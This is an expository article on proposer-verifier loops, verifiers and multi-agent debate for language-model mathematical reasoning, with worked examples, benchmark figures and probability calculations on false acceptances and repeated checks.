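# Proposer-verifier loops in mathematical reasoning and how they differ from multi-agent debate

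## Proposers, verifiers and debaters

In a proposer-verifier loop for solving mathematical problems, a language model called the proposer writes a candidate solution and a verifier checks it. The verifier is a second model, a second call to the same model, or a computer program, and it returns a score, a verdict or a list of errors. Depending on this output, the procedure accepts the candidate, sends it back for revision or replaces it with another.

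Multi-agent debate also uses several models, or several copies of one model, but it lets them respond to one another. In one version, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own. In another, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. A language model that fails a problem on one attempt often solves it on another, and debate and verification both start from this fact, but it is difficult to tell which attempt to trust.

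### Sampling more than one solution

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the same problem yields essentially the same solution every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, two runs will eventually diverge, and because each token depends on all the earlier ones, a small difference can lead to a different method or a different mistake. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Zero amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used temperature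 zero for a single best attempt and 0.7 for a hundred different ones.

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 that comes to about 67% for five samples and 99% for twenty. This quantity is the coverage. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it without assuming a value for p. They draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k samples contains at least one of them:

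1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over all the problems in a benchmark. Coverage is a ceiling, since reaching it takes someone or something that recognises the correct sample whenever there is one. Brown and colleagues treat that recognition as a separate property, which they call precision. It comes for free where a program can check every sample, and it is hard to get for word problems.

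### Final answers and proofs

How a solution is graded depends on what the problem requires. A final-answer task ends in a number or a short expression, which a program compares with a reference answer. GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, works this way. A proof task requires an argument, and the grader has to follow every step. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which were open-ended. A step failed if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake, and a solution passed only if all its steps did. By this standard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

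A model can therefore score well on final answers even when few of its proofs are valid. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini found the right final answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% when the steps also had to be correct. Models also rank differently on proofs than on final answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy but differed significantly in how often they gave a valid proof with the answer. Newer models write much better proofs, though a gap between answers and proofs may remain. On the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the tasks and scored 75% on the automatically graded final answers. These two figures aren't directly comparable because only some of the problems have such answers.

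The distinction also limits which methods apply. A program can count how many samples end in the same number, but it may find no matches to count among proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can have almost no sentences in common.

### One problem, five designs

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate their method with a school problem that suits the other designs equally well. The problem asks how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems. One model in their transcript got this wrong twice. It first guessed 40 rubies and answered 225. Later it had the correct 140 rubies but subtracted 35 again when counting the emeralds, and answered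 560.

Suppose a proposer draws five samples and makes both mistakes. The mix of answers and the scores are invented for illustration.

| Sample | Rubies | Emeralds | Total | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 245 | 560 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 595 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 140 | 245 | 560 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 225 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 140 | 245 | 560 | 0.31 |

**Majority vote.** The simplest design ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent total, here 560, which is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. The correct answer then needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, not an absolute majority. The hypothesis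 fails in the chest problem because the misreading about the emeralds is a natural one and several samples share it. If the model makes that mistake 60% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong total more likely to win.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, define the recoverable headroom as the probability, over problems, that at least one proposed answer is correct (P = 1) but the majority answer is wrong (V = 0). The chest example counts towards this headroom because sample 2 has the right total but loses the vote. No method that only picks among the existing answers can improve on the vote's accuracy by more than this headroom.

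In **best-of-N**, a verifier scores each solution separately, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. In the table that is sample 2, so one accurate score outweighs three votes. An inaccurate score can also decide the answer, which would have been 560 if the verifier had given sample 1 a 0.95. If the verifier returns only "correct" or "incorrect", the procedure can instead keep drawing samples until one passes. Passing a wrong solution is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. In both variants the proposer gets no feedback, so the verifier doesn't affect the solutions it writes.

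*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a loop in which the proposer revises its proof using the verifier's feedback. Two instances of GPT-5 take turns under different instructions. The first writes a proof, and the second either accepts it or rejects it with an explanation of what is wrong and where. The rejected proof and the feedback go into the next attempt, up to a fixed number of rounds. On the chest problem, the proposer might first answer 560. The verifier would flag the line "2 × 140 − 35 = 245" because the problem asks for twice the rubies with nothing subtracted, and the proposer would correct the line and reach 595. A calculator would not have caught this mistake, because the arithmetic is right and the error is in how the proposer read the problem. After the loop, Le Duc and Liberti use a proof assistant, a program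 that mechanically checks whether a proof in a formal language is valid, and a human checks that the formal statement matches the original. They warn that readers should not take any of the proofs as correct until this work is complete.

Exchange debate, the procedure of Du and colleagues, has no separate checker. Several copies of a model answer independently. Each then receives the others' full solutions and is told to update its response, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins. On the chest problem, one of two agents answered 595 in every round, while the other went from 225 to 560 to 595. In its second answer, the agent that changed used the other's solution, adopting the figure of 140 rubies and explaining the error in its own earlier count. Its third answer, as printed, gives no reason beyond agreement with the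 other agent. It may have found its mistake or simply deferred to the other agent, and an agent that simply defers will also accept a wrong answer.

In **judged debate**, two agents defend different answers before a judge, who picks one. Suppose one agent argues for 595 and the other for 560. The first points out that its opponent's 245 emeralds are not twice 140, and the opponent must defend that number or lose. The judge doesn't have to solve the whole problem, because the dispute has narrowed to one line that is easy to check in the question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge reads the transcript after a fixed number of rounds, and each debater tries to get the judge to pick its answer. Neither debater has any reason to change its mind, whereas the purpose of an exchange debate is for agents to change theirs.

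### Whether checking is easier than solving

The argument for using a verifier is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A person may recognise a name they could not recall, and a sudoku that takes an hour to fill in can be checked in a minute. The formal counterpart in computer science is the question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea of a "generation-verification gap" in language models to both the everyday asymmetry and the P versus NP question. Cobbe and colleagues likewise gave as a reason for training verifiers that verification is generally simpler than generation.

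In mathematics written in ordinary language, checking is less reliably easier than solving than it is in sudoku. An answer such as 595 includes no evidence that it is correct, so a checker has to reread the question and redo much of the work, and may repeat the proposer's misreading. Theory doesn't settle whether checking is easier in general. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that when a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate, by solving the problem and comparing. When many answers are correct, as with proofs, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker must be able to judge any answer it is given. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure, but it can be hard to decide whether two given networks differ.

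When the checker is a language model, how much it helps has to be measured, and the results are mixed. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that models from early 2025, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, were at or near chance in telling correct olympiad proofs from clearly wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues got better results later that year when they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, each model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right, and so would match the share written correctly. Only the margin above that share is evidence of checking ability. The weaker verifiers in the same study marked almost every step as correct.

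The benefit of verification also depends on which model does the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more likely a solution was to be correct once a verifier had accepted it. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked those of a different model family. One reason is that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Another may be that recent models already check their work as they write, which would leave few errors for a further round of self-checking to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

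### Where the designs came from

Trained verifiers for mathematics date back to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI briefly trained a model on GSM8K, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the correct final answer. They trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the second picked one, which raised accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. A known flaw was that the labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Self-consistency, introduced in 2022, needs no trained verifier and has been the standard baseline since. As researchers moved from school problems to proofs, the flaw in the labels became the central difficulty, because a proof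 often has no final number to check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to judge directly. Two agents state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The method depends on a claim they regard as empirical, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debates serve mainly to train the agents, and a trained agent can answer directly without a debate.

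Du and colleagues used "debate" differently in a paper that first appeared in 2023. They cite Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as their inspiration, and they aimed to get more accurate answers from existing models without a judge or any training. In their main experiments, three copies of ChatGPT exchanged answers over two rounds and scored higher on arithmetic and school mathematics than a majority vote among copies that did not communicate.

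"Debate" now refers to two protocols, and a result about one is little evidence about the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes debate before a judge, which is a means of oversight, from "debate" in which models discuss in turn and then vote. The names for the other roles also vary, but are less likely to cause confusion. Cobbe and colleagues call the proposer a generator, Lu and colleagues call it a solver, and Le Duc and Liberti call it a prover. The verifier is called a critic when it writes out its objections and a reward model when it returns only a number.

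## How a verifier picks or accepts solutions

When a verifier only picks or accepts solutions, its value depends on what it examines and how many of the solutions it receives are correct.

### Scoring the final answer

An outcome verifier, also called an outcome reward model, returns one number for a whole solution. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) the definition is

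p = ORM(q, x)

where q is the problem, x is the solution and p is the estimated probability that the final answer in x is correct. Training labels are cheap, because a program can compare each sampled answer with a reference answer. At test time there is no reference answer, and the verifier has to judge from the text alone.

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K is of this kind. They trained it on about 750,000 labelled solutions to 7,500 problems. They stopped training the proposer after two passes through the data, although its accuracy on single attempts was still rising, because further training made its solutions too similar to give the verifier a useful choice. They also had the verifier give an estimate after every token. A version that gave only one estimate, at the end, learned faster at first but soon overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples at the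 expense of new ones.

The earlier comparison with a thirtyfold increase in model size comes from training on the full training set. In that setting, a proposer and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a model) slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. But if computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller pair takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the larger model. With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit.

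Two further results suggest that the verifier's checking was shallow. A large proposer with a small verifier did much better than a small proposer with a large verifier, and even a verifier much smaller than its proposer was useful. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the verifier may often have relied on coarse cues. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 per problem and then fell. A larger set contains more correct solutions, but also more unusual wrong ones that the verifier may overrate, and past some point the harm from these outweighs the benefit of more correct solutions.

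### Scoring each step

A process verifier, or process reward model, scores each step in light of the steps before it:

p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t)

where x_t is step t of the solution. On the chest problem, a good process verifier would score "175 − 35 = 140 rubies" highly and give a low score to the line that arrives at 245 emeralds. An outcome label only marks the whole solution as wrong.

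Labels for single steps are hard to get. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), the earliest efforts relied on human experts, whose labels for the dataset PRM800K were high-quality but expensive. Later methods such as Math-Shepherd automated the labeling. They sample several continuations from each partial solution and label its last step with the share that reach the correct answer. If a proposer continues ten times from the line with 140 rubies and reaches 595 gems in seven of them, that line gets a label of 0.7. From the line with 245 emeralds, the proposer reaches 595 only if it corrects the mistake, so the label will be close to zero.

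Such a label measures how promising a partial solution is for a particular proposer, not whether it is valid. A line that restates the problem is valid but makes no progress. A wrong line can get a high label if the proposer usually corrects it later.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared step labels with outcome labels. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small proposer and trained three series of verifiers on the same solutions, changing only the labels. The first series used step labels from a large process verifier, which replaced human graders. The second used that verifier's judgement of each solution as a whole, and the third used whether the final answer was right. Step labels produced significantly better verifiers at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels came second, noticeably ahead of final-answer labels.

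The gap between the two kinds of outcome label arises because final-answer checking also passes solutions that reach the right answer by luck, as on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues thought the MATH benchmark of competition problems arguably exaggerates this weakness, so they treated the large verifier's whole-solution labels as the fairer baseline. Step labels still outperformed that baseline. Both sets of labels came from the same large verifier, so the advantage probably comes from showing where a solution goes wrong. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that process verifiers reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH in Lightman and colleagues' work.

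To rank whole solutions, a procedure has to combine each solution's step scores. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them, while *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) takes the lowest score for two of the three verifiers it tests. Multiplication penalises long solutions even when no step looks suspicious. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95.

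*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process verifiers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These verifiers also did worse than language models that critique a solution in words.

### Writing out a check

A generative verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of a solution before giving a verdict. In the analysis, it can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample. It needs no special training, and because its output is random, a procedure can sample several verdicts on the same solution and average them into a score. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that judgements of competition proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model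 from OpenAI, averaged nearly 17,000 tokens under one set of instructions, so 32 judgements of one proof would take more than half a million tokens.

The instructions had a large effect on the verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues gave the model 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and took the majority of five judgements on each. With a general instruction to review the solution step by step, the model accepted 95% of the correct proofs, but only 42% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter instruction to act as an olympiad grader and report every gap in the argument, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct. The same model can therefore be a lenient or a severe verifier, and readers cannot tell which from a single accuracy figure.

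A verifier can judge every step separately and accept a proof only if all its steps pass. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this on a second set of 429 proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs that were accepted fell from 79% to 36%. Small error rates accumulate across steps, so a checker that passes each correct step 95% of the time, with independent errors, accepts a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time.

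Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with human graders made a smaller verifier more selective. The share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, and it still accepted about 95% of the correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested it on solutions to 19 hard final-answer problems, where half of the solutions had the right answer. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63% after training, a change within the noise. They suspect that the model had mainly learned to recognise a poor style of proof, such as missing justifications, and had improved little at finding mathematical errors. Although a strict judge may have good reason to reject a solution with the right answer, accepting one with a wrong answer is a clear error, and more than a third of the solutions the verifier accepted after training had wrong answers.

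Superficial cues can also inflate a verifier's measured accuracy. On test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, the rule calls the proof correct only if the text contains a divider made of three hyphens. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often get geometry wrong and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to use that divider.

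### Choosing among scored solutions

Best-of-N uses only the ranking at the very top. A weighted vote keeps the idea of a majority vote but adds up the verifier's scores for each answer in place of the number of samples:

W(a) = sum of v_i over all samples i whose answer is a

where v_i is the score of sample i. In the earlier table for the chest problem, the three samples that ended in 560 had scores of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.31, which add up to 1.06. The one sample that ended in 595 scored 0.91. A weighted vote therefore returns the wrong total even though best-of-N returns the right one. In other cases the weighted vote is the safer method, because one overrated solution can't easily outvote several good ones.

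As a compromise, Cobbe and colleagues took a vote among only the solutions the verifier ranked highest. Voting among the top three to five worked best with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples. Including more solutions in the vote reduces the influence of any one mistaken score, which matters more as the number of samples grows.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared plain and weighted votes and estimated the computation each needs. Their proposer was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics, and their main verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored steps. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from MATH and 675 harder ones from OlympiadBench. The last column gives the computation per MATH problem in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

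| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote, 5 samples | 75.2% | 35.4% | 9.1 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5% | 38.7% | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 78.0% | 38.6% | 52.0 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5% | 43.6% | 253.1 |
| Beam search on step scores | 77.4% | 38.5% | 338.9 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1% | 45.0% | 290.2 |

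With the same number of samples, the verifier's weights add about three to five percentage points. Most of that advantage disappears when compute is matched. A weighted vote over 5 samples uses slightly more compute than a plain vote over 25, because the verifier is much larger than the proposer and has to read every sample. In that comparison, the weighted vote is 1.5 points ahead on MATH and level on OlympiadBench. The MATH result also favours the verifier, since its training data came from MATH problems. With the compute used for the 25-sample weighted vote, a plain vote could use about 140 samples, but the main results don't include that comparison. The plain vote gained only 1.3 points on MATH between 5 and 25 samples, so it probably would not have caught up there, but it was still improving faster on OlympiadBench.

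The methods in the last two rows use the verifier while the proposer is still writing. Beam search generates several candidates for the next step and extends only the partial solutions with the highest scores. If the verifier overrates a wrong step, every surviving solution may contain it. On a sample of 100 OlympiadBench problems, beam search on step scores got worse once the search grew to about five chains with five candidates each, much as accuracy fell beyond 400 samples on GSM8K. Across all five benchmarks in the study, which also cover science, common sense and logic, beam search averaged 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for a single sample.

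Verifier-guided self-consistency, Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, makes the selection random. The proposer suggests a next step, and the procedure accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α

where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct, Q is the estimated probability that a continuation will reach the right answer, and α sets how much to trust these estimates. The two estimates address the difference between a valid step and a useful one. A step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 passes 72% of the time at α = 1 but only about 4% of the time at α = 10, the setting in the table. After five rejections the procedure picks one of the five suggestions at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Even at α = 1, it rejected all five suggestions in about 46% of steps, so this fallback does much of the work. The method beats the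 25-sample plain vote by 4.6 and 6.3 points, at 6.5 times the computation. Its lead over the 25-sample weighted vote is only 0.6 and 1.4 points.

A verifier can be smaller than its proposer. Hong and colleagues left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged and trained three 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers to choose among its solutions to 500 MATH problems. A single solution was right 57.7% of the time. With 16 samples per problem, a verifier trained to predict a score for each step raised this to 73.8%, and one trained to rank pairs of alternative steps raised it to 67.4%. The third learned to give each partial solution a value equal to the sum of the values of its observed continuations, with 10 for a correct ending and 0.1 for a wrong one, so one successful continuation is enough to keep the value high. This verifier reached 74.6%, nearly the same as the 74.7% of a model that had gone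 through full reinforcement learning and answered once. Perfect selection would have reached 88.6%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 samples was right, so even the best verifier achieved only about 55% of the possible gain over a single solution.

It is unclear whether these verifiers beat a majority vote. Hong and colleagues report a baseline of 73.9% for 16 samples without a verifier, which they describe as both random sampling and an upper bound. It can't be either, since a random pick would score about 57.7% and perfect selection scores 88.6%. If the baseline is a majority vote, the best verifier beat it by less than one point, or three to four problems, and the other two did worse.

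The results on problems with few correct samples are more informative. Where at most 2 of the 16 samples were correct, a random pick succeeded 8.5% of the time and the best verifier 27.0%. A majority vote is of little use on such problems, because two correct samples win only if the wrong answers are widely scattered. On the problems that the model trained with reinforcement learning never solved in 16 attempts, the two conventional verifiers scored 1.7%, below the 2.7% for a random pick, while the best verifier scored 6.9%.

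Proofs have no majority-vote baseline, so methods of judging them are compared with each other. A verifier can score each proof separately or read two at a time and choose the better one. Mahdavi and colleagues found neither method clearly better, partly because one of their test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by more than three percentage points. The methods differ more clearly in how many verifier calls they need. Comparing every pair among 256 proofs takes 32,640 calls, while judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192. Mahdavi and colleagues used a knockout tournament of 240 comparisons to reduce the field to 16 proofs, then judged each of those 32 times, for a total of 752 calls.

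On problems with final answers, this combination clearly outperformed majority voting and solved every problem on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, in each of eight runs. On one problem from the 2025 US olympiad, chosen because it was at the limit of the proposer's ability, it returned a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did. One problem is too few to estimate how much the combination helps with proofs.

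### Why harder problems need better verifiers

As a problem gets harder, correct solutions become rarer. If a proposer succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the coverage for 16 samples, meaning the chance that at least one is correct, is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97.2%. At p = 0.02 it is only 27.6%, and restoring it to 97.2% takes 177 samples. Drawing that many may be feasible, but most of the additional samples are wrong, and the verifier could mistakenly accept any of them.

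Consider a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions at p = 0.2, 200 are correct and 180 of these pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 80 pass. An accepted solution is therefore correct with probability 180/260, or 69%. At p = 0.02 only 20 are correct and 18 of these pass, along with 98 of the 980 wrong ones. The probability falls to 18/116, or 15.5%, although the verifier is no worse than before. In general,

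P(correct | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where a is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and b is the share of wrong ones. To get back to 69% at p = 0.02 with a = 0.9, b has to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. A proposer that is ten times less likely to succeed needs a verifier that makes about twelve times fewer false acceptances. In practice the requirement is probably higher still, because errors in hard proofs tend to be more difficult to spot, so b is likely to rise just when it needs to fall.

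One remedy is to check a solution several times and accept it only if it passes every check. Huang and Yang's system for olympiad problems requires five passes. How much this helps depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes each time. The table compares two cases at p = 0.02, and in both a single check accepts 10% of wrong solutions. In the first case, all errors are independent. In the second, half the false acceptances recur, so 5% of wrong solutions pass every check, and the other 95% pass any one check with probability 5.3%. False rejections are independent in both cases.

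| Passes required | Correct solutions that survive | Accepted solutions that are correct, independent errors | Accepted solutions that are correct, half recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 62.3% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 93.7% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.9% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 35% | above 99.9% | 12.5% |

Five verification passes are almost as good as a proof if the verifier's errors are independent, but they barely help if the same errors recur. In that case, the result gets worse after the second pass, because further checks keep removing correct solutions while missing the same mistakes every time. Agreement among repeated checks by one model is weak evidence unless there is reason to think its errors vary.

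Even if a verifier judges most solutions correctly, most of those it accepts will be wrong when its false acceptances outnumber the correct solutions it receives. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, had written for two of the hardest problems of the 2025 US olympiad. All 48 were wrong. GPT-5 correctly rejected 41 of them, or about 85%, but accepted the other seven. Taking a majority vote over five judgements didn't fix the problem, and neither did including a correct solution in the prompt. This is a small sample from late 2025, and later models may judge better.

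### The different costs of false acceptances and false rejections

A false rejection usually leads to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. The difference is larger when the verifier checks a solution as the proposer writes it, because every later step then builds on any mistake the verifier accepts. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical theory around this asymmetry in *Verify to Amplify*. They call accepting a wrong step a soundness mistake and rejecting a correct step a completeness mistake.

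Checking each step can greatly raise the chance of reaching a correct solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the proposer gets each one right with probability 0.2, given that the earlier ones are right. Without checking, it writes a fully correct solution about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries at each step, it finishes a correct solution 89% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejects half the correct steps but never accepts a wrong one, doubling the limit to 40 tries still gives 86%, and every finished solution is correct. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, each accepted step is right with probability 69%, so only 2.5% of finished solutions are fully correct. Extra tries can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances.

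Balcan and colleagues prove general bounds for a procedure of this kind, which either completes a solution or answers "I don't know" when it runs out of tries. Let γ be the share of problems on which at least one of the available proposers has a reasonable chance of finding each next step. Then, except with a small probability δ that training fails,

P(wrong solution) ≤ ε_s

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

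Here ε_s and ε_c depend on how many false acceptances and false rejections the verifier makes while learning. Only false acceptances enter the first bound, so a verifier that never makes one never lets a wrong solution through. The proposers can also specialise, with one supplying an algebraic step and another a geometric one, and together solve problems that none could solve alone.

A learner can make many more mistakes if it must never accept a wrong step. In Balcan and colleagues' model, the learner starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with an expert. The learner judges a series of solutions, and after each one the expert identifies the first wrong step, if there is one. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates can discard at least half of them after every mistake, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner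 that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the learner makes 1,023 false rejections.

Allowing even a few false acceptances changes this sharply. If the learner may make k of them, its total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

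where n is the number of candidates. For n = 1,024 this gives 1,023 mistakes at k = 0, 44 at k = 1, 18 at k = 2 and 12 at k = 3. These are worst cases, and some problems have a structure that makes strictness cheap. To check solutions to a river-crossing puzzle, for example, a learner can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject all others. Each mistake then adds a legal move to the list.

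The theory assumes that some candidate verifier is perfect and that an expert is available during training. Neither is certain for difficult mathematics. It also assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it.

False rejections also do harm. At p = 0.2, the proposer needs five attempts on average to replace a correct solution that the verifier rejected, and at p = 0.02 it needs fifty. If the verifier rejects the same valid idea every time, more attempts will not help. A false rejection can also lead to a false acceptance later, because the proposer may respond to the rejection of a correct step with an unusual one. Balcan and colleagues construct an example in which this unusual step is wrong and never appears in the records of a perfect verifier's decisions, so a verifier trained only on those records has no basis for rejecting it. In this example, training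 the verifier on solutions that result from its own decisions reduces the rate of false acceptances by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of candidate verifiers.

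## Revising solutions from a verifier's error reports

When a verifier only picks or rejects solutions, a proof with one repairable gap is no more useful than a hopeless one. If the verifier also lists the errors it found, the proposer can keep the sound parts and repair the rest. This takes more model calls per solution, and it works only if the reports are accurate and the proposer acts on them.

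### A loop for olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition in which school students write full proofs for six problems. The same language model is used for every role, with different instructions for each, and has no access to web search, code or other tools.

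The model first writes a draft, under instructions to prioritise rigour over finding the answer and to present a partial result that it can prove if it can't find a complete solution. Huang and Yang looked at a random selection of drafts and found them poor. They attributed this to the limit on how much a model can reason per request. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the limit is 32,768 tokens, and the model almost always reached it.

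Next, the model reviews its own draft and tries to improve it. This step gives it another 32,768 tokens for reasoning, and Huang and Yang consistently saw better solutions afterwards. The model has not yet received an error report, so some of the pipeline's benefit may come from longer reasoning rather than verification.

The model then acts as the verifier. It checks the solution step by step as a strict olympiad grader and writes a bug report, but it is instructed not to correct any errors. The report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. One of Huang and Yang's examples is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a sufficient argument, such as exchanging a limit and an integral without showing that this is valid.

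After a critical error, the verifier skips every step that depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. After a justification gap, it assumes the step is true and continues, so the report also covers later mistakes. In the chest problem, "2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds" would be a critical error, while a solution that stated 140 rubies without showing the subtraction would have at most a gap. The proposer can often fill a gap with a few more lines, but a critical error may require a different argument.

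In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes any item that is not a real problem. It then corrects the solution, and the new version goes back to the verifier. If the model disagrees with an item, it rewrites the relevant passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and stops if critical errors or major gaps persist. Huang and Yang run it several times, hoping to get a correct solution. In their experience, the verifier seldom misses a critical error, and a few more checks would very likely catch one it missed, but they did not measure this. As the earlier calculation showed, five checks add little protection against an error that the verifier misses every time.

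### How strong the olympiad result is

The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang compare this with best-of-32 results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. For those results, each model picked the best of its own 32 solutions to each problem, and human graders marked its choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

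Huang and Yang give the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, although solving five of the six problems would be 83.3%, and they don't explain the difference. Each IMO problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and 85.7% is 36 points, which would fit five full solutions and one point for partial progress on the sixth. The baselines also look like shares of points, since 38.1% is 16 out of 42.

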